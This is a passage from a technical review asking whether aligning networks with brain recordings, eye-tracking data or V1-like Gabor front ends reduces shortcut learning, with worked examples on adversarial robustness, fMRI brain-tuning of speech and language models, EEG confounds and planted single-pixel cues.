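Even if the coarse-structure explanation had held up, it would give no reason to expect a network to rely less on grass. A meadow that fills the lower half of a picture is coarse structure, so a network that depended more on low frequencies could still use it. That network would lose some fine detail about both the animal's fur and the blades of grass.

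In another version of the experiment, the researchers filtered the unwanted frequencies out of some of the training pictures. The networks' reliance on those frequencies changed less cleanly, and their robustness did not improve. The researchers suggest that filtering makes a cue less available but doesn't discourage the network from using it where it remains. Similarly, if a network uses grass as a shortcut for recognizing cows, removing the grass from half of the cow photographs leaves it just as predictive in the other half.

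### Stronger baselines and larger changes

Most of these comparisons use an undefended network as the baseline, so they show that brain data can help such a network, but not that brain data improve on adversarial training. Adversarial training protected networks far better than the mouse data did, and in simulations, Mineault and colleagues found little extra benefit from combining it with matching internal activity.

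If *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) is right, copying the brain's representations more accurately would not necessarily make a network more robust to perturbed images than adversarial training already does.

A gain in robustness is not enough to show that a network has acquired a brain-like representation. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. Their representations had become quite different from those of ordinary networks, but were no more similar to the brain's. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP did match human fMRI responses better, so whether robust networks are more brain-like may depend on the networks and the measure of similarity.

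The attacks are also much smaller than the changes that reveal a background shortcut. Shao and colleagues (2026) changed each colour value by at most 7/255, which is enough to fool a network but far too little to replace a pasture background with sand. Apart from the shape-and-texture test, none of these experiments put a known cue in conflict with the label, and none controlled how often such a cue appeared with the label in training.

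### Are brittle features shortcuts?

Resistance to attacks is still arguably evidence about shortcuts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are vulnerable because they use features that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

In their best-known experiment, they slightly changed training pictures so that a network mislabeled them, then trained a new network on the changed pictures with those wrong labels. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network did much better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The tiny changes must therefore have contained features that are useful for real classification. Shao, Ren and colleagues agree, and describe these features as brittle and poorly aligned with those that people use.

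A simple calculation shows how a feature can be both predictive and brittle. Suppose photographs of cows contain a faint pattern that raises or lowers each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.005, and photographs of camels contain the reverse pattern. The rest of each image varies independently from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each pixel alone is barely informative, but averaging over all of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.0025, so a network that checks for the pattern is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 4/255, or about 0.016, can reverse the pattern, which reduces accuracy almost to zero.

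If a network recognizes cows by an image pattern that is not part of what "cow" means, the pattern is a spurious cue and the network has learned a shortcut. Training on brain data would reduce this kind of shortcut learning if it made the network rely less on the pattern. This is the best reason to count the experiments in this section as relevant evidence.

A network can become more resistant to attacks while continuing to use grass as a cue, because grass is spurious but not brittle. In the earlier greenness example, small perturbations were too weak to change the label of a typical pasture picture.

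A network that stops relying on faint patterns has to get its accuracy from other cues. In ordinary photographs of cows, those include both the cow's body and the pasture, so the network might come to rely more on the grass than it did before. Moayeri and colleagues found that many adversarially trained networks depended more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. Neural alignment may have a different effect, since it does not train networks against attacks.

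The results for PHC suggest that a network could become more resistant to attacks without becoming more resistant to background shortcuts. Shao and colleagues found that PHC guidance made a network more resistant to attacks than guidance from V4 or LO did. But PHC overlaps with the scene-selective parahippocampal place area, so guidance from it might also strengthen the network's representation of pasture. Testing the PHC-guided and TO-guided networks on images of cows away from grass would show whether the region that helps against attacks also helps against a background shortcut.

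## Networks trained on human brain data or gaze and tested for shortcuts

Very few researchers have trained a network on human recordings and then checked whether it relies less on a spurious cue. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, review more than twenty attempts to use neural data as a training signal. They list benefits including higher accuracy, resistance to noise and attacks, and better generalisation across visual categories, but not lower reliance on a known cue. Some of this work has a different aim, such as Lu and Wang's (2025) *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, which trained a network on human fMRI data to make it a better model of the brain.

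The most direct test so far is the experiment by Lin and colleagues on photographs of rooms.

### Rooms without their usual objects

A network can learn to recognise a kitchen by the food in it and then fail on a kitchen with no food. Lin and colleagues studied this shortcut in images of bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms and kitchens. They built a MATCH set, in which the usual objects are present, and a MISMATCH set, in which they are missing. The brain data came from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of fMRI responses to photographs.

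Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned convolutional networks, including a ResNet, and Transformers that had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. A squared-error brain loss pulled the features of an intermediate layer towards patterns of voxel activity. This narrowed the ResNet's gap between MATCH and MISMATCH accuracy by 24%. They call the result a proof of concept and highlight no comparable figure for the Transformers.

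A narrowing "by 24%" normally means a relative reduction, which would turn a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 15.2 and leave about three quarters of the problem in place. (If it meant 24 percentage points, the original gap must have been at least that large.) Two quite different outcomes would produce the same figure, as these invented numbers show:

| | MATCH accuracy | MISMATCH accuracy | Gap |
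|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Aligned network copes better without the objects | 90% | 74.8% | 15.2 points |
| Aligned network does worse with the objects | 85.2% | 70% | 15.2 points |

Only the result in the middle row would be encouraging. The size of the test set also matters. With 100 MISMATCH pictures, a rise from 70% to 74.8% would mean about five more correct answers, which is roughly the standard error of the accuracy.

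The MISMATCH set is also an easier test than a set with conflicting cues. Removing the food from a kitchen takes away a cue, but nothing in the picture suggests a different room. A bedroom with a tray of food on the bed would be a harder test, because a network that relied mainly on food would answer "kitchen". Some of the gap may be unrelated to shortcuts, since a picture with fewer objects contains less information about the room. People also recognise scenes less accurately when objects are missing, so the ideal gap may not be zero.

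It is also debatable which objects count as spurious cues. Food is a spurious cue for "kitchen" because it isn't part of what the word means, but a bed is arguably part of what "bedroom" means. Spatial layout is also limited as a core feature, because a kitchen and an office can have much the same three-dimensional shape. Objects are then the best evidence available, so a network that ignored all of them would avoid the food shortcut but confuse many rooms.

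### How knowledge of the shortcut can enter

Lin and colleagues point out that their method needs no explicit shortcut annotations, so nobody has to mark the food in each training picture. However, the targets were voxel patterns known to be less sensitive to the shortcut cues. To know that, someone must first have decided which cues were shortcuts, or at least that the network should rely on layout rather than objects.

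Suppose a scan covers 1,000 voxels, of which 300 respond strongly to food and 200 respond to layout but hardly at all to food. If researchers train a network to match only those 200, they have already removed the shortcut, food, from the training target. This could still be useful, because the same voxels might work for any number of unlabeled pictures. But it is a weaker result than showing that brain data make a network less likely to learn shortcuts nobody has identified.

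Two comparisons would help separate the effect of the brain data from the effect of selecting the voxels. One would use the same number of voxels, chosen at random from the same regions. The other would take the units in an ordinary network whose activity changes least when the food disappears, and use their activity as the training target. If this also narrowed the gap by 24%, the brain data would be unnecessary. Lin and colleagues' abstract mentions neither comparison, nor a shuffled control, so the reported figure is not yet evidence that the brain's responses caused the improvement.

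The squared-error loss is another reason for caution, because it does not necessarily penalise units that respond to food, and the final layer could keep using them.

Lin and colleagues also made attention maps with Grad-CAM. After alignment, the maps shifted from individual objects towards the structure of the whole scene, especially after alignment with activity from the scene-selective cortex. This shift would fit a network that had learned to use layout, but a map spread over the whole room would also fit one that used the overall colour of the walls.

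Scene-selective cortex would be a poor training target for a network that classifies cows photographed on grass, because the scene is the spurious cue. Researchers would have to choose different voxels for that task, which would require knowing what kind of shortcut it involves.

### Speech models tuned on fMRI

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, started from evidence that speech models match the brain's language regions mostly because of low-level sound features, such as which phonemes are present. They wanted the models to represent more of what the words mean.

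Moussa and colleagues worked with Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn by predicting hidden stretches of audio, and with the encoder of Whisper, which learns from audio paired with text. Each had about 90 million weights. The fMRI data came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories, about 6.4 hours in total. Moussa and colleagues trained a separate model for each listener, using only voxels that responded reliably when the same story was repeated. The model received 16 seconds of audio at a time, and a linear layer on top of its averaged output learned to predict the listener's voxel responses. Training updated the weights of both the model and the linear layer to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

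To find out how much a model's brain similarity depended on sound, they predicted its internal activity from a low-level feature, subtracted the prediction, and measured the brain similarity of what was left:

low-level impact = 100 × (original similarity − remaining similarity) / original similarity

Brain-tuning raised similarity to the late language regions by about 30% in Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly in Whisper. It reduced low-level impact in these regions for all three models. Neither measure changed significantly in the primary auditory regions, which mostly process the sound itself.

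Low-level impact does not measure shortcut reliance, and it can fall even if a model uses sound exactly as before. Suppose a model starts with a brain similarity of 0.40, and removing the sound features leaves 0.10. The impact is 75%. Brain-tuning then raises the similarity by 30% to 0.52, and removing the sound features leaves 0.22. The impact falls to 58%, although the sound features still account for 0.30, because the added similarity comes from something else. Whisper's total similarity, however, did not rise significantly, so its lower impact suggests that the part due to sound did shrink.

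The brain-tuned models also did better on most of the practical tasks Moussa and colleagues tried, including transcription and identifying words. The exception was emotion recognition, which depends heavily on tone of voice. The models improved even though the fMRI stories added less than 0.7% to the audio they had originally trained on.

The study used good controls. Models tuned on fMRI data in the wrong order generally did worse than the original models, so beating them would not mean much on its own. A stronger control replaced the brain responses with the internal activity of a version of Whisper with 800 million weights. This target depends on the audio just as a brain response does, but it helped less than the brain data on most tasks. Further training on the story audio alone made little difference. Targets from text-based language models improved performance on two tasks, the same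 two on which brain-tuning helped most. This supports the idea that the brain data supplied information about language, but it also suggests that text could supply some of that information more cheaply.

In the nearest thing to a cue-conflict test, Moussa and colleagues checked whether a model's internal activity for a word was more similar to its activity for a word that sounds alike or for one with a related meaning. For example, "divine" sounds like "divide" but is closer in meaning to "god". The developmental test of shape and texture bias makes a similar comparison. Brain-tuning moved the late layers towards meaning. A follow-up, *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), found that the early layers remained good at capturing spectral features while the late layers improved on more complex tasks. The tuned models therefore still contained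 sound information that a classifier trained on top could use.

Moussa and colleagues conclude that the brain-tuned models rely less on low-level features on tasks that require understanding meaning. Their experiments make this plausible but don't test it, because better performance and different internal activity don't show which features produced the answers. A direct test could use spoken commands to a voice assistant. In the training data, only the music requests, and all of them, would contain the word "play". The test set would include "don't play anything, just turn off the lights", and the experimenters would count how often each model started the music. To test a purely acoustic cue instead, they could have one speaker record all the music requests, then swap the speakers at test time.

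### Language models and reasoning

Experiments with text began earlier. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict brain activity. The changes partly carried over to participants whose data the model had not seen. The tuned model was no worse at language tasks than ordinary BERT, which suggests that the tuning did little harm but doesn't show that it helped.

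Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, approached the question from the other side by making models less similar to the brain. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights, along with fMRI data from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or a set of stories. The training loss was

total loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

Merlin and Toneva produced a misaligned model by adding a layer that learned to predict the fMRI data and reversing the gradient that flowed from it into the rest of the model. The added layer got better at predicting the data while the model's other weights changed to make that prediction harder. The language loss kept the model good at predicting words. A control model went through the same procedure with the fMRI images in the wrong order, so it kept its similarity to brain activity. They compared the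 two models only where both predicted words about equally well and the misaligned model was significantly worse at predicting brain activity.

On more than 200 datasets that test knowledge of grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning, the misaligned models did worse than the controls more often than they did better. The difference was clearest for meaning and syntax, and it fell just short of significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055). A third set of models, trained to predict brain activity better, outperformed the controls.

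This experiment intervenes on brain similarity, which makes it much more informative than a correlation among existing models. It shows that the information in a language model that helps predict brain activity overlaps with the information the model needs for language. This overlap is expected because the recordings come from regions that process language, so removing everything that predicts them is bound to remove some information about nouns and verbs.

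The datasets measure what a simple classifier can read from a model's internal activity. A network can contain information that it mostly does not use, as the centre-cropped ResNet-50 showed for shape. None of the comparisons Merlin and Toneva describe puts a spurious cue in conflict with the right answer. Suppose most of the contradictory sentence pairs in a training set contain the word "not". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds "not". A reader's brain also responds to "not", so a model with high brain similarity might represent the cue particularly well.

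In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) used fMRI data from people doing deductive reasoning. They found directions in a language model's internal activity that were related to the brain activity, then shifted the model's activity along those directions while it answered. They also used the brain data in fine-tuning. Across ten models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, the largest gain in accuracy was 13 percentage points. Some of the benefit carried over from one type of reasoning to another, which suggests that the models had not merely adapted to one set of puzzles.

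Xiao and colleagues describe the result as a step towards more robust AI, but they do not report a test with a spurious cue. In deductive reasoning, an obvious candidate for such a cue is whether the conclusion sounds true. A conflict set would consist of arguments whose believability and validity disagree. For example, "all cows eat grass, Daisy eats grass, therefore Daisy is a cow" is invalid but has a believable conclusion, while "all animals that eat grass can fly, cows eat grass, therefore cows can fly" is valid but has an absurd one. People often judge such arguments by their conclusions too, so it is hard to predict whether guidance from human brains would reduce the error or reinforce it.

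Brain data do not always have an effect. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to improve models' moral judgement with fMRI recordings of people reading about harmful and harmless acts. The researchers fine-tuned four BERT-type models on the recordings, on a dataset of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. According to *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, an informal account of the same project, adding the brain data did not consistently improve accuracy over training on ETHICS alone. One model improved by 1% on the harder test set and 2.5% on the ordinary one, but these gains were within the margin of error.

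Brain similarity did not improve either. The experiment therefore never produced the more brain-like models it was meant to test, which makes its null result weaker evidence against alignment than it would otherwise be. It does show that adding a brain loss does not guarantee a more brain-like model. Shortcut experiments would also benefit from checking whether brain similarity increased, since a network that has not become more similar to the brain cannot be used to test whether similarity helps.

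### Gaze as a cheaper signal

Eye tracking is much cheaper than brain scanning, and the data are easier to interpret. If people look at the cow in a photo and hardly glance at the grass, their gaze shows a network which part of the image is relevant.

*Gaze-Guided Learning* introduces Gaze-CIFAR-10, a dataset of eye movements recorded as people looked at small photographs in ten categories. One part of the system processes the sequence of gaze positions, a vision Transformer processes the picture, and the system then combines the two. The method is meant to avoid shortcut biases that arise when a network attends to the wrong parts of the picture. The paper reports that it localises the relevant parts better, which is a reasonable step towards that aim but does not replace a conflict test.

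It matters a great deal whether a network receives gaze data during testing or only during training. If it receives a person's eye movements along with each test picture, the person has already done part of the task by finding the object. The context network that received a box around each object had a similar advantage. A fairer design uses gaze only during training, for instance by adding a penalty when the network's attention map differs from the gaze map, and then tests the network on pictures alone.

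Gaze, like an attention map, shows only locations, so it should help most when the spurious cue and the core feature are in different places, as with a pasture and the cow in it. It could also help the chest X-ray network that learned to identify the hospital from a metal token. A radiologist looking for pneumonia has little reason to study the token, so a gaze penalty would discourage the network from using it. Researchers could test this by comparing accuracy on scans with the usual token and scans with a token from a different hospital.

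A suitable control would replace the recorded gaze with a fixed blob in the middle of each picture, because photographers tend to centre their subjects and people tend to look at the centre anyway. If the blob worked as well as the recorded gaze, the benefit would come from photographers' tendency to centre their subjects.

Gaze also raises the question of whether brain data add anything to what a person's behaviour already reveals. Kapitonova and Ball made a comparison of this kind in motor control. They trained networks to move a simulated arm to a target and, in some runs, to match recordings from the motor cortex of macaques making similar movements. Other runs used the macaques' recorded hand movements as the extra target, or neural recordings assigned to the wrong movements. These are the median squared errors in mm² for Transformers on the targets used in training, with data from two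 of the three animals:

| Extra training target | Monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 31.4 |
| Shuffled neural data | 39.4 | 28.5 |
| Recorded hand movements | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| Neural data | 12.2 | 8.6 |

Neural data gave the lowest error in 10 of the 18 combinations of network, animal and set of targets, and hand movements did in the other 8. Pooled tests favoured neural data on two of the three sets of targets. Neural data therefore had some advantage, but hand movements provided most of the benefit. The results for Monkey 1 also show that a shuffled control can perform much worse than a plain network with no extra target, so an aligned network should have to beat both. An equivalent experiment on shortcuts would train one network on fMRI responses to pictures of cows, another on people's gaze at the same pictures, and a third on their answers.

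### When the recordings contain a shortcut

Brain data can introduce a shortcut of their own. Some early attempts to train image networks on brain data used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. Kapitonova and Ball note that the interpretation of this work is disputed because of the order in which participants saw the pictures.

In a *block design*, a participant sees all the pictures from one category in a row, then all the pictures from the next. EEG signals drift slowly as people tire and the contact between electrodes and skin changes, so recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever is on the screen. In a block design, this makes the drift a spurious cue to the category.

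Suppose the average voltage at one electrode is 3 microvolts higher during the cow block than during the camel block, purely because of drift, and that individual recordings vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 microvolt. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the averages will be right about 93% of the time, and would be just as accurate if the participant had not seen the images. Testing on held-out recordings from the same blocks does not reveal the problem, because the drift predicts the category in those recordings too.

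An image network can inherit this error. If researchers train it to reproduce features extracted from the EEG, and those features mainly encode the block, the network learns to predict the category label in another form. Its accuracy may well improve, but not because of how the brain processed the pictures. This training would not discourage background shortcuts either. If all the pictures in the cow block show grass, the network can predict the block by detecting grass.

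Critics raised the problem of temporal correlations in 2020. Palazzo and colleagues, whose group had developed some of the EEG-trained networks, replied the same year that a properly run block design keeps the bias small. The two sides disagree about how much EEG drift contributed to the published results, and the amount may vary between datasets. Researchers can test for this by recording EEG during the blank periods between blocks. If a classifier can identify the nearest block from those recordings, drift alone carries information about the category.

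The usual shuffled control would not detect this problem. Shuffling recordings across all the pictures breaks the link between drift and category as well as the link between the brain's response and the picture, so the aligned network would beat the control even if drift were the only useful signal. Shuffling recordings only among pictures of the same category is more informative because it preserves the link between drift and category. If the benefit remains, it does not depend on how the brain responded to individual pictures, but it could come from either drift or the brain's response to the category. Separating these explanations requires changing the experiment, for instance by showing the pictures in random order so that cows and camels are equally common at every stage of the drift.

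## Networks built to resemble early visual cortex

Researchers can avoid the problems of noisy or confounded recordings by building knowledge of the visual system into a network's design. The usual method is to replace the first layer of an ordinary image network with a fixed *front end*, a set of filters that imitates V1. Training then changes only the later layers, so the network cannot develop a first-layer filter specialised for a shortcut. One group has tested such a front end by planting spurious cues in the training images.

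### What a V1-like front end keeps and discards

The main component is a bank of *Gabor filters*. Each one is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges:

filter weight = exp(−(*x*² + γ²*y*²) / 2σ²) × cos(2π*x*/λ + φ)

Here *x* and *y* are distances from the centre, measured across and along the stripes. λ is the width of one light-dark cycle, σ sets the size of the patch, γ sets how elongated it is, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. The filter multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results. The response is large where the picture contains an edge or stripe of the same orientation and width. It is close to zero on a uniform surface, because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel.

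A filter bank with many orientations and stripe widths keeps most of the contours in a picture, but loses most of the information about overall brightness, gradual shading and detail much finer than its narrowest stripes.

Some front ends also imitate two types of V1 neuron. A *simple cell* passes on positive filter responses and sets negative ones to zero, so it preserves which side of an edge is brighter. A *complex cell* squares the responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, then adds the squares. If the two responses to an edge are *A* cos θ and *A* sin θ, where θ depends on the edge's exact position, the sum is *A*² for any θ. The complex cell therefore keeps the edge's orientation and scale but discards its exact position and which side is brighter.

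The last component is random noise. A real V1 neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of its spike count is roughly equal to the mean. If a unit's mean response is 0.32 spikes, the standard deviation is about 0.57, so a single response is unreliable. Averaging over 100 units with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 0.057. Noise should therefore obscure a cue carried by only a few units much more than a cue carried by thousands, such as a field of grass.

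### A single pixel as a shortcut

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, first planted shortcuts for ordinary networks. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels and added one of three cues to each training picture:

- Salt-and-pepper noise turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, with a different rate for each category.
- Additive noise shifted every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The average shift depended on the category and could be as large as 50 steps on the 255-step scale, while individual pixels varied by only 4 steps around it.
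- The third cue was one pixel out of 50,176, whose position and colour varied slightly around an average for the category.

VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pre-trained on ImageNet, were trained further and then tested with the same cue as in training, with another category's cue, and with no cue. Conflict accuracy is the accuracy with another category's cue. Chance accuracy is 10%.

| Planted cue | Same cue as in training | Another category's cue | No cue |
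|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Nearly 100% | 10% or below | Near 10% |
| Additive noise | Nearly 100% | Reduced, but higher than with no cue | Near 10% |
| Single pixel | Nearly 100% | 10% or below | Near 10%, somewhat higher for ResNet-101 |

The networks had thus learned almost nothing else they could use. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) gave every picture in a category exactly the same noise pattern or pixel. Accuracy fell to zero when they swapped these cues between categories.

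A network came to rely on the pixel even after it had learned to recognise the objects. Malhotra and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on unaltered pictures until it was about 90% accurate, then continued training with the pixel added. Conflict accuracy fell to 0%, and accuracy without the pixel fell almost to chance. In another experiment, only three of the ten categories had a pixel. The network recognised the other seven well, but its accuracy on those three fell below chance when the pixel was missing, presumably because it had learned that a picture without a pixel belonged to one of the seven.

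Even when only 90% of the training pictures had the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was around 70%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on unaltered pictures. When 70% of the training pictures had the pixel, accuracy was still below that of the network trained on unaltered pictures. Penalising large weights, a standard way to encourage more general solutions, made accuracy worse.

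### The same cues behind fixed Gabor filters

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with 64 fixed Gabor filters, covering eight orientations, four stripe positions and two degrees of elongation. Each network used a single stripe width, between 3 and 8 pixels per cycle, and took 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images as input. The front end had no complex cells or added noise.

With stripes of about 4 or 5 pixels per cycle or wider, the salt-and-pepper noise and the single pixel no longer had a noticeable effect. Accuracy was about the same whether the cue was right, wrong or missing, and close to the roughly 70% that a Gabor network reached when trained and tested on unaltered pictures. Additive noise still affected the Gabor networks, but they stayed well above chance in all three tests.

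The filter formula shows why a single pixel becomes harder to use. With stripes of 5 pixels per cycle and the middle of the three bandwidths the researchers tried, σ is about 2.1 pixels. A round filter of this size responds about 14 times as strongly to a matching striped pattern as to a single pixel with the same contrast. The filters still respond to the pixel, but much more weakly than to the contours of an object. The front end therefore makes the pixel less available, in the sense used earlier, without making it less predictive.

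Additive noise is harder to block, probably because it mostly changes overall brightness and not fine detail. Gabor filters nearly cancel such a change in the middle of a picture, but not at the borders, where part of the filter extends beyond the picture. What remains there may be enough to identify the category.

The single-pixel result is the most convincing of the three. An ordinary VGG-16 trained from scratch on small pictures also depended on the pixel, so the change in picture size does not explain the difference. However, the Gabor network had an advantage because its pictures were greyscale, which removed the pixel's colour.

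The salt-and-pepper result is less clear because this cue is much weaker in small pictures. If the ten noise rates were evenly spaced between 3% and 6%, neighbouring categories would differ by about 167 altered pixels in a large picture but by only 3 or 4 in a small one, where the number of altered pixels varies randomly by about 7. Malhotra and colleagues had to strengthen the cue before an ordinary network relied on it as much in small pictures as in large ones. They do not say which strength they used for the Gabor networks.

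The experiment also lacks a control front end, such as a fixed blur or a bank of fixed random filters of the same size. A blur would weaken the pixel too, so the result shows that a fixed filter can block this shortcut, but not that the filter has to resemble V1. Accuracy fell well below the roughly 95% that an ordinary network reaches on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the missing colour and the single stripe width, and part to the removal of fine detail that people do not use.

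They do not claim that Gabor filters make a network prefer shape. They write that the network would still base its answers on a predictive feature large enough to pass through the filters. Even a 3 × 3 square passes much more easily than a single pixel, since the filter described above responds over four times as strongly when centred on the square. A photographer's signature or a metal token on an X-ray has edges at several scales and would probably pass too.

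### VOneNet and the role of noise

The best-known V1-like front end came from a study of adversarial attacks. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from 102 macaque V1 neurons. Networks that predicted the recordings better also resisted weak attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85. Hoak and colleagues later found a much weaker relationship between robustness and average similarity across neural benchmarks.

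Dapello's team then built VOneNet to test whether a more V1-like first stage would make a network more robust. It has 256 simple-cell and 256 complex-cell channels, whose filters vary in orientation, scale and size as macaque V1 neurons do. Each filter sees one of the three colour channels. Noise is always on, during both training and testing. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted |
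|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| ResNet-50 with V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

The front end protected against attacks as well as adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images much less. But the attacks were very weak. Those that capped the change to each colour value set the cap at 1/255.

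Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small network and attacks of up to 8/255, a standard strength. The V1 front end kept 9.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while adversarial training kept 31.5%. When they replaced the front end with an off-the-shelf wavelet transform and plain Gaussian noise, the network kept 20.7%, with similar accuracy on unaltered pictures. Wavelets, like Gabor filters, are localised wave patterns, so the result counts more against the need for details from monkey neurons than against filters of this general kind.

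To find out which parts of VOneNet mattered, Dapello and colleagues removed or altered them one at a time and retrained the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change to the front end | Unaltered | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +2.6 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| No fine-scale filters | −4.7 | −3.8 | +1.9 |
| No coarse-scale filters | +0.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
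| No simple cells | −2.1 | −2.0 | −4.8 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Filter properties drawn evenly from the same range | −0.5 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Without noise, the front end lost almost all of its 34.7-point advantage under attack. But adding noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the overall gain in robustness, so noise alone does not explain the advantage. With the noise switched off only after training, the model kept more than half of its gain under attack, so training with noise had also changed what the later layers learned.

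These experiments did not test whether networks rely on a planted cue. Noise contributed most to VOneNet's robustness, but the Gabor networks that ignored the single-pixel cue had no noise. A front end's robustness to attacks is therefore a poor predictor of which shortcuts it blocks.

### Whether the filters have to match real neurons

Drawing the filter properties evenly from the biological range had little effect on VOneNet, which suggests that the exact mix of filters does not matter much. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) concluded that the mix does matter for corrupted images. They used a smaller network and smaller images, and removed the network's noise to isolate the effect of the filters.

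The network with evenly distributed properties was 8.7% less accurate on corrupted pictures, in relative terms, than the one with the biological mix, and it did worse on all 15 types of corruption. The biological version was about 7.9% better than an ordinary network, so the evenly distributed filters appear to have given no benefit.

Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to which filters most influenced later layers. In the evenly distributed version, the most influential filters included many very small ones tuned to the finest detail, a combination rare in V1. They reject the idea that the biological mix simply blurs the image, because both versions had similar numbers of fine-scale filters. However, the fine-scale filters responded more weakly in the biological version, so the front end could still have reduced the influence of fine detail.

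The exact tuning of the filters seems less important for planted cues. Malhotra and colleagues found similar results across all three bandwidths and most stripe widths, and conclude that the filters' general form matters more than their exact values.

### Adding the retina

Visual signals pass through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay station, before they reach V1. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a stage that imitates both. On small corrupted images, a stage imitating V1 raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet by about 10% in relative terms, the new stage by 13%, and the two together by 18%.

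A larger version followed in Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Its first step imitates adaptation to light:

adapted value = (pixel − average of the picture) / average of the picture

The adaptation step changes a pixel of 0.6 in a picture that averages 0.4 to 0.5. Halving the light changes the pixel to 0.3 and the average to 0.2, but the result is still 0.5, so the step discards the overall level of illumination. It would not fully remove a cue like the additive noise above. Adding 0.2 to every pixel changes the pixel to 0.8, the average to 0.6 and the result to 0.33, which leaves a difference in contrast. Later steps compare the centre of each small area with its surroundings and then even out contrast across the picture. Some of the filters compare red with green or blue with yellow,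 so they keep colour information.

Piper and colleagues also measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues:

| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on stylised pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 36.3% | 75.4% |
| With V1 stage | 31.6% | 38.8% | 72.9% |
| With retinal and V1 stages | 48.9% | 38.6% | 70.4% |

Shape bias more than doubled, though this may be weaker evidence than it appears that early vision contributes to the human preference for shape. The retinal stage added 17 points of shape bias but no accuracy on the stylised pictures, which a network has to recognise mostly by shape. The network may therefore have given fewer texture answers without recognising shapes any better.

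Results from removing parts of the front end support the same conclusion. Shape bias rose much further when the researchers removed the pathway that carries colour and fine detail, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 70.5% to 60.7%. The filters also remove some high-frequency detail, which alone can raise shape bias. Hermann and colleagues got a shape bias above 48.9% using only augmentation and longer training.

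A network that resembles later stages of the visual system may not show even this change in the score. CORnet-S, a network modeled on the ventral stream, has recurrent connections, which feed a stage's output back into that stage, but it scored about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. Dapello and colleagues made CORnet-S much more resistant to attacks by adding their V1 front end, but they did not test the combined network on conflicting cues.

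### Grass behind a front end

A front end can remove a shortcut only if the cue depends on information that the filters discard. A single-pixel cue depends on such information, but most backgrounds do not. In a picture of a cow in a pasture, a V1-like front end may remove the finest blades of grass, but it keeps coarser tufts and the line of the horizon. VOneNet also keeps much of the colour, because grass produces different patterns of contrast in the red, green and blue channels. An even tint over the whole picture would be harder for VOneNet to use, since its filters mostly cancel uniform areas.

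Complex cells may even make a pasture easy to recognise. Their responses, averaged over part of a picture, describe how much contrast there is at each orientation and scale, but not exactly where it is. This describes a texture such as grass well, and nothing in the front end makes the later layers less likely to associate that texture with cows.

Objects that act as spurious cues pass through the filters for the same reason. Food in a kitchen has contours, and no filter bank can distinguish them from the contours that define the room.

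A fixed front end can imitate the limits of early vision, but not whatever made people overlook clearly visible cues in the feature-blindness experiment.

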